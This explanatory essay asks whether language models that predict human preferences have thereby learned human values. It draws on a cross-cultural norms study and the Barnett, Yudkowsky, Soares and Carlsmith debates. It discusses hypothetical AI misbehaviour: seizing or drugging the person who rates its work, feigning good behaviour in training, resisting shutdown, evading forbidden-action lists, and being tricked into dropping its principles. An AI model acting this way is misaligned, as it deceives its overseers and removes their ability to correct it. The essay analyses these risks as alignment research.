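The hardest preference to predict is one that resembles nothing the model has read about. On an imaginary island, for example, people find a pot beautiful only if it leans slightly away from its handle. They have no similar taste in houses, boats or anything else, no other culture shares the preference, and no visitor has written about it. Even the imaginary chili test is easier, because a taste for chili resembles other pleasures that start out unpleasant.

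Knowing the islanders' other attitudes would not help much, because a model needs some evidence about which attitudes go with a liking for leaning pots. Suh and colleagues' models could predict opinions on new topics because the same groups of Americans had answered thousands of related questions. A survey of the islanders' views on religion and family would probably not reveal their taste in pottery.

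Relying on similar wording could make the prediction worse. People usually describe leaning pots as "crooked" or "faulty", so a model that used these associations would predict that the islanders dislike them. Stereotypes would not reveal the preference either. A model that read that the islanders' pots were never straight might guess that the islanders were careless potters.

On the island, a model could identify the preference with any confidence only from examples or feedback. Suppose a pot can lean in eight directions relative to its handle, all equally likely to be the one the islanders prefer. A guess would be right one time in eight. If islanders could say which half of the remaining directions included their favourite, three answers would narrow the eight directions to four, then two, then one. Real answers would be less consistent, as the life story study showed, so a model would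 need more of them.

The learner would also need examples that separate the possible reasons for a preference. If every leaning pot it saw came from the island's oldest kiln, it could not tell whether people liked the lean or the kiln, however many pots they bought. It would need to know what they thought of a straight pot from the old kiln, or a leaning pot from another kiln.

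## What good prediction would show about teaching AI human values

Suppose a model did work out which way the islanders like their pots to lean. It would be tempting to conclude that teaching an AI human values is mostly a matter of better prediction. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. Language models predict human preferences well.
2. They can do this even for preferences that nobody has described to them.
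3. A good enough predictor can serve as a usable statement of human values.
4. Developers can make an AI system act on that statement.

If all this is true, developers could give an AI human values, including respect for contingent tastes such as a liking for chili, without writing those values down. Better test scores would support only the two claims about prediction. Even if a model predicted people perfectly, its predictions might not amount to a statement of values, or an AI might not act on them.

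### What people would do and what they think is appropriate

Models predict average preferences fairly well in heavily studied populations, such as Americans. They do much worse at predicting differences between societies and between individuals. Borah and colleagues revealed a further weakness in their study of conflicts between custom and personal wishes by asking the same people separate questions about norms and preferences.

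The researchers recruited 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and collected 4,098 judgements of 63 scenes. In one scene, at an American restaurant, the customary tip is 15 to 20 per cent, but the diner would rather round the bill to the nearest dollar. Participants chose what they would do in the person's place and which action people would consider appropriate.

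Brazilians and Indians were more willing to follow the personal wish themselves than they thought was appropriate. Americans and South Africans leaned slightly the other way. These gaps were modest, but they mean that a predictor cannot infer preferences from norms alone.

The models matched the majority's view of what was appropriate better than they matched the majority's own choices. The reverse would be more useful for value learning, because a system that serves people needs to know what they want, not only what their neighbours would accept.

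Matching the majority is also a weak test. If 55 people in 100 would start eating before the host and 45 would wait, a model that always answers "start" matches the majority but is wrong about the other 45 people. Qwen, a small Chinese model, was among the best at picking the majority's personal choice but among the worst at estimating how many people made it.

Borah and colleagues tested whether models could predict which scenes divide people. They had the models answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, then checked whether a model's answers varied most on the scenes where people's answers varied most. The best correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Describing the person to the model did not reliably improve its predictions of the shares either. It raised DeepSeek's average error from 9.2 to 12.8 percentage points and lowered that of OLMo, another small model, from 27.8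 to 21.7.

Larger models may do better. GPT-4o invented the personal wishes in the scenes, so they may not reflect what people in those countries would really want. Participants also could not choose a compromise.

There is less evidence that models can predict preferences nobody has described. The best evidence concerns how Americans respond to texts, and nobody seems to have published a test of tastes that rules out contamination. How much this matters depends on what the AI will do. An assistant that plans dinners can rely on tastes that people have already written about. A much more powerful system would create options that nobody has had before, as in the ice cream argument.

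### Barnett's case that GPT-4 made progress

In 2023, people argued at length over whether a predictor can serve as a statement of values. The dispute drew on older stories about machines that follow instructions too literally. In one, by Yudkowsky, a person whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and a wish-granting device throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

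Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that GPT-4 should make people who told such stories more optimistic. He distinguished between an AI understanding human values, developers having an explicit function they can consult to find out how good or bad any outcome is, and an AI caring about good outcomes. An AI's understanding does not guarantee that developers have such a function, because an AI that understands people could lie or stay silent.

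Barnett wrote that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected it to be hard both to build a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones and to make an AI care about human values. Yet GPT-4 could give a sensible answer when asked whether throwing a mother out of a burning building was a good way to rescue her. Barnett judged that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and expected later models to close the gap. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the whole alignment problem was easy.

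Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the observation about everyday moral questions is more likely to hold now than it was then. It is less likely to hold for culturally contingent preferences, because a model can predict that nobody wants their mother thrown from a building without being able to predict whether a particular village likes its curry painfully hot.

### What Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied

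Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligent machine to predict people well. He had written about the difficulty of getting values into an AI's preferences, which he considered a different and much harder task than getting them into its predictions. Barnett answered that this missed the point, since he had repeatedly written in the post that MIRI did not expect AI to misunderstand people. The post was about the function that developers could consult.

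Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, accepted this clarification but doubted that such a function had ever been an important part of the problem. Another participant compared it to calling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which is also easy to arrange but would not make a superintelligent machine safe. Defenders of Barnett's view pointed out that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while an AI system could consult a built-in language model at every step, with all the relevant information.

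Soares objected more specifically that the hard part of specifying values is finding a description of what is good that still leads to good results when a very powerful machine pursues it as far as it can. Knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is the easy part. Soares did not think ordinary people could write such a description directly, so a model that matches them would not have one either. Small errors in how the model represents people's reasoning about values could grow into large differences in the result.

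This disagreement is partly about how good the function has to be. Human-level judgement is probably enough to guide an assistant through ordinary tasks, but it may be far too little to guide a machine that will reshape the world and accept no corrections. Barnett thought MIRI's earlier writing had implied that human-level judgement would be enough, at least for AI systems built to do limited tasks.

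Soares also described a task that the next models would probably fail. Developers would train a model only on text up to 1990, or remove everything written by the community that discusses these questions, and then ask it what superintelligent machines ought to do. Soares doubted that the model would propose an indirect answer, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they thought carefully. This is the same kind of test as asking talkie about sushi, though Soares thought it would measure the relevant ability only loosely.

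### What people want now and what they would want on reflection

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "human values". Barnett mostly meant what people say they value and how they judge particular cases. The MIRI side often meant what people would endorse after learning more and thinking longer. Yudkowsky calls one version of this coherent extrapolated volition. Reading can teach a model the values people express now. To learn what they would endorse after reflection, the model would have to do much of that reflection itself, including working out arguments that nobody has made yet.

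People's contingent preferences can differ from the ones they would hold if they knew more. Some Fijian women avoid moray eel during pregnancy, and a minority of them also avoid freshwater eel. If the women who avoid both learned exactly which fish carry ciguatera toxins, they might keep the rule about moray eel and drop the one about freshwater eel. Or they might keep both, because the rules had come to express respect for their grandmothers. A survey of their present opinions would not show which they would do.

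If "values" means what people would prefer after careful reflection, everyone's values include preferences that nobody has described, because the reflection hasn't happened. No text contains these preferences, so training data contamination cannot explain a correct prediction, but researchers also have nothing to score the prediction against. There may not be a single answer. If eight copies of the same music market produced different hits, eight copies of the same village might reflect carefully and end up with different rules.

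Reflection probably does little to change people's taste for chili. Most chili lovers already know that the burn isn't injuring them, and they enjoy it anyway. For tastes like this, a value learner would mostly need an accurate account of what people like now.

### Why perfect prediction leaves preferences open

A deeper problem with treating a predictor as a statement of values would remain even if the predictor never made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that knowing everything a person will do in every situation is not enough to determine what that person wants.

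In their notation, a person has a reward function R, which gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner p turns R into behaviour and includes all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The resulting behaviour is the policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to infer p and R from it.

For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. In the simplest case, the planner ignores the wants completely and always produces the same behaviour. Three explanations therefore fit anything that anyone does:

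- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
- The person is perfectly irrational, hates everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

Suppose a diner named Mei chooses the hot curry over the mild one. She could value hot at 1 and mild at 0 and pick the higher number, or value hot at 0 and mild at 1 and pick the lower number. Reversing both her preferences and the rule she uses to choose leaves her behaviour the same.

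Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot rule out these absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, as scientists usually do. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program reproducing all of Mei's behaviour takes 1,000 lines. "She wants nothing and does this" might take 1,005. A sensible account of her tastes and typical mistakes might take 1,200, because it adds information that her behaviour does not contain. The reverse of the sensible account would take about 1,201.

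The preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations and barely separates the sensible account from its opposite. The proofs hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts the problem with physics. A physicist can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions, but an assistant also acts on the preferences it infers. If it decides that Mei hates hot curry, it will try to keep her from eating it. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some set of preferences consistent with the person's behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

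### Three explanations of one curry

Several ordinary explanations fit Mei's habit of ordering the hottest curry, even for a more realistic observer who would not suspect her of hating everything she does. These explanations call for different ways of helping her.

| Explanation | What Mei wants | How she chooses | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the burn | The burn | Sensibly | Keep the chili |
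| She errs about pain | The flavour, without the burn | She forgets how much the last curry hurt | Remind her, or offer a milder curry |
| She wants to impress | Her friends' admiration | Sensibly | Keep the chili when friends are there |

More observation helps rule out some explanations. If Mei also orders the hottest curry when she eats alone, she is probably not trying to impress anyone. But an observer could still believe that she is, by supposing that she vaguely imagines an audience. The idea that she is mistaken about pain is even harder to rule out, because the observer can count each new hot curry as another instance of the mistake.

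Asking Mei does not completely solve the problem either. Her answer that she loves the burn is one more piece of behaviour to interpret, and someone who thinks she misjudges pain can say that she misjudges her own enjoyment too. Armstrong imagines an alien who believes that people are sincere only when they speak in public and with strong emotion. If someone calmly told the alien in private that this was wrong, it would think they were being insincere.

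People rarely get stuck like this. They assume that someone who has eaten a dish a thousand times knows whether they like it. The assumption works well for curry but badly for cigarettes, since many people who have smoked for thirty years wish they could stop. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. Observation alone cannot supply them, but Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful that a few might be enough to infer the rest from data.

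Language models have more evidence about people's preferences than an observer who sees only behaviour. Novels, reviews and letters are full of judgements that someone loved a meal, regretted a purchase or was only showing off. A model that learns from them learns many of the assumptions people use to tell a preference from a mistake. This is a good answer to the theorem in everyday cases, and it makes Barnett's view more plausible than it would seem from a theory based on behaviour alone.

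But the assumptions differ between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If a man turns down a better job to live near his parents, one observer may think he values being near family, while another may think he failed to resist pressure. A model that learned mostly from people who hold the second view could predict the man's decision correctly and still treat it as a mistake and try to help him reverse it.

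### An assistant that takes away the burn

The first practical danger is a system that removes pains people seek. For example, a kitchen assistant that plans a family's meals might treat the burn of chili as a harm to reduce, and gradually substitute a pepper with the same aroma and less capsaicin. Similar systems might drop the sad songs from a playlist or the exhausting runs from a training plan.

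The family may eat what they are served without complaining, and the assistant records that they finished it. If the assistant has stopped serving spicy food, its records contain no evidence that they would have preferred it. More seriously, the children, unlike those in Rozin's Mexican village, may never acquire the taste, and the assistant's belief that people dislike the burn would then be correct about them.

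An assistant that made the opposite error would also do harm. If it had learned that people enjoy pain they know to be harmless, it might make a meal spicier for someone who only tolerates chili, or keep recommending sad films to someone who is grieving.

### A system that serves the average of two towns

A second danger is that a model will underestimate how much societies differ, as current models do with everyday norms. Suppose people in one town like their food at a heat of 2 out of 10, and people in another like it at 8. A model that underestimates the difference by half would predict 3.5 and 6.5. Meals cooked to those predictions would be only 1.5 points off, so few people would send them back.

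If people come to like what they are served, the difference between the towns shrinks from 6 points to 3. If a new model trained on records from those kitchens made the same error, the difference would fall to 1.5, and with the next model to 0.75. Real tastes would not follow this pattern so exactly, and restaurants and families would go on cooking as before. The calculation only shows how an error too small for anyone to notice could add up if one system fed, taught or entertained a large part of the world.

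Exaggerating differences between countries can also harm people. In their larger set of scenes, Borah and colleagues found that models put custom first more often in East, South and Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern settings, and allowed personal wishes more readily in Western and Latin American ones. A user in India could therefore get more pressure to conform than a user in Canada with the same wish. People often disagree about their own country's customs, so those customs are a poor guide to what any one person wants.

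The models also deferred more often to wishes about taste, style or identity than to wishes based on habit or comfort. They would therefore defer more often to a diner who describes chili as part of who they are than to one who is simply used to it.

### Getting a system to act on the values it can predict

Even a perfect account of what people want would not help them if the AI did not act on it. Bensinger suggested that getting an AI to act on what people want might be harder than getting it to predict what they want, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. If a kitchen assistant expects Mei to send back the hot curry and she finishes it, the assistant can correct its belief. But if it always predicts her reactions correctly and aims to use up cheap ingredients, her reactions will give it no reason to change that aim.

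A critic answered that developers decide what training penalises, and can penalise bad actions as firmly as false statements. Bensinger replied that a system with an unrelated goal might behave well in training because it had worked out that this served its goal. Learning half of human values also creates no pressure to learn the other half, whereas an AI with half the skills it needs has a reason to acquire the rest.

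When Barnett and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2024, Barnett argued that developers with a reliable function for rating outcomes would only need to make an AI care about the function's ratings, a much simpler target than everything in human values. Yudkowsky objected that the function has to exist physically somewhere. If the ratings come from a person pressing a button, a powerful AI might discover that drugging the person or seizing the button produces higher ratings than doing good. Barnett was more optimistic that people could stay in control, because judging an AI's work is usually easier than doing it, and other AI tools can help.

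Joe Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Anthropic, gave a different reason for hope in a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He argued that natural selection could not make people want to spread their genes, because for most of history nobody had that concept. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, before developers shape their behaviour, so those concepts are more likely to end up in the models' motives. Carlsmith added that people who treat bad AI behaviour as evidence that the problem is hard should also take the many cases of good behaviour into account.

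Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current AI systems are strange underneath, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in machines smarter than people. An argument from 2026 is similarly mixed. Developers can now write principles in plain English and train a model to follow them in situations they do not mention, which makes the problem tractable, but users can still trick models into dropping the principles. Models also sometimes generalise in unwelcome ways. After researchers trained one on the narrow task of writing insecure code, it behaved badly in unrelated conversations.

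Borah and colleagues' study of custom and personal wishes gives a small example of how unpredictable training can be. It compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The training made Llama much more likely to allow personal wishes and Mistral more likely to favor custom. Neither developer is likely to have intended this.

### Asking instead of predicting

An AI system may not need to predict every culturally contingent preference. A good waiter in a new town asks customers how hot they like their curry, brings what they order, and takes it back if it is wrong. If an AI system reliably did the same, its ignorance of local tastes would only mean that people had to answer a few questions and sometimes got something they didn't want.

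Carlsmith argues more generally that small flaws in an AI's values are disastrous if the AI will pursue those values without limit and accept no correction. They matter much less if the AI follows instructions, lets people change it or switch it off, and never tries to take power. Carlsmith compares such an AI to a program that sorts pictures of cats, which can be reliable enough to use without agreeing with people about every strange picture.

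The AI would have to treat this obedience as a rule about what it does now. Someone with a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if refusing means telling five lies later. Likewise, the AI should let people switch it off now, even though it can't follow any instructions afterwards. An AI that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist being switched off.

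Asking people what they want reduces the need for prediction, but an assistant still has to judge when to ask. Suppose serving the wrong curry lowers a guest's satisfaction by 10 points and asking a question lowers it by 1. The assistant should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10 per cent. If it estimates that only 5 per cent of guests in a town want hot curry, it will serve mild curry without asking and expect to lose an average of 0.5 points per guest. If 60 per cent actually want it hot, the average loss will be 6 points.

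A model that underestimates how much people differ will ask too few questions, and it will ask least where it is most mistaken. The correlation of 0.24 is therefore worrying, because it suggests that those models were poor at identifying which situations divide people. Developers could reduce the problem by having systems ask more often than their estimates recommend, though the extra questions would annoy people.

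The system also has to be inclined to ask and to accept the answer, so this approach relies heavily on the claim that developers can shape what an AI does. Yudkowsky has argued that human text teaches little about accepting correction, since people don't hold it as a value in everyday life. Another participant in the 2023 discussion replied that people write about accepting correction constantly, because it amounts to doing what one is told.

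Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that an AI pursuing a goal will find ways around any list of forbidden actions. For example, if developers told a kitchen assistant to cut costs but forbade it to remove chili from the menu, it could keep the hot curry on the menu but make customers wait an hour for it. Carlsmith proposes limiting both the harmful options an AI has and its willingness to use them.

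### When nobody can answer

Asking people what they like works best with adults who know their preferences and can state them. A woman with advanced dementia in a nursing home may have eaten chili every day for seventy years. If she can no longer speak, the assistant that plans her meals can't ask her, and it might mistake her poor appetite for a symptom of her illness. It could still ask her daughter, look up where she grew up, or add a little chili to one dish and watch whether she eats more. A good prediction would suggest which small, reversible experiment to try first.

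Some people can say what they want now but don't know what they would come to like. An American in 1930 who was offered slices of raw fish on rice would probably have refused them, but might have loved them after the third try. Most people dislike chili the first time they try it. An assistant that treated that reaction as final would respect their current preference but prevent them from acquiring a new one they might have had. If it kept serving them chili because it expected them to start liking it, it would be overruling them. For food, a reasonable compromise is to offer a small taste and accept a refusal, but it is harder to let someone try emigrating or having a child on a small scale.

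Other decisions come too quickly or too often for a system to consult everyone affected, such as when it runs a city's traffic or filters millions of messages. It can ask a sample of people beforehand, but then it has to predict what everyone else would want, and its mistakes are likely to affect groups that the sample missed.

We cannot ask future people what they want. Suppose an AI system helps decide which crops a region will grow over the next century. It cannot find out whether people in 2120 will want hot peppers, and predictions from present tastes may fail, as they would have in India before chili arrived. It could let those people choose for themselves by preserving the seeds of many varieties, which are cheap to store. But if the region has to decide whether to flood a valley for a reservoir, it cannot keep both options open, and whoever decides will have to guess what future people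 will want.
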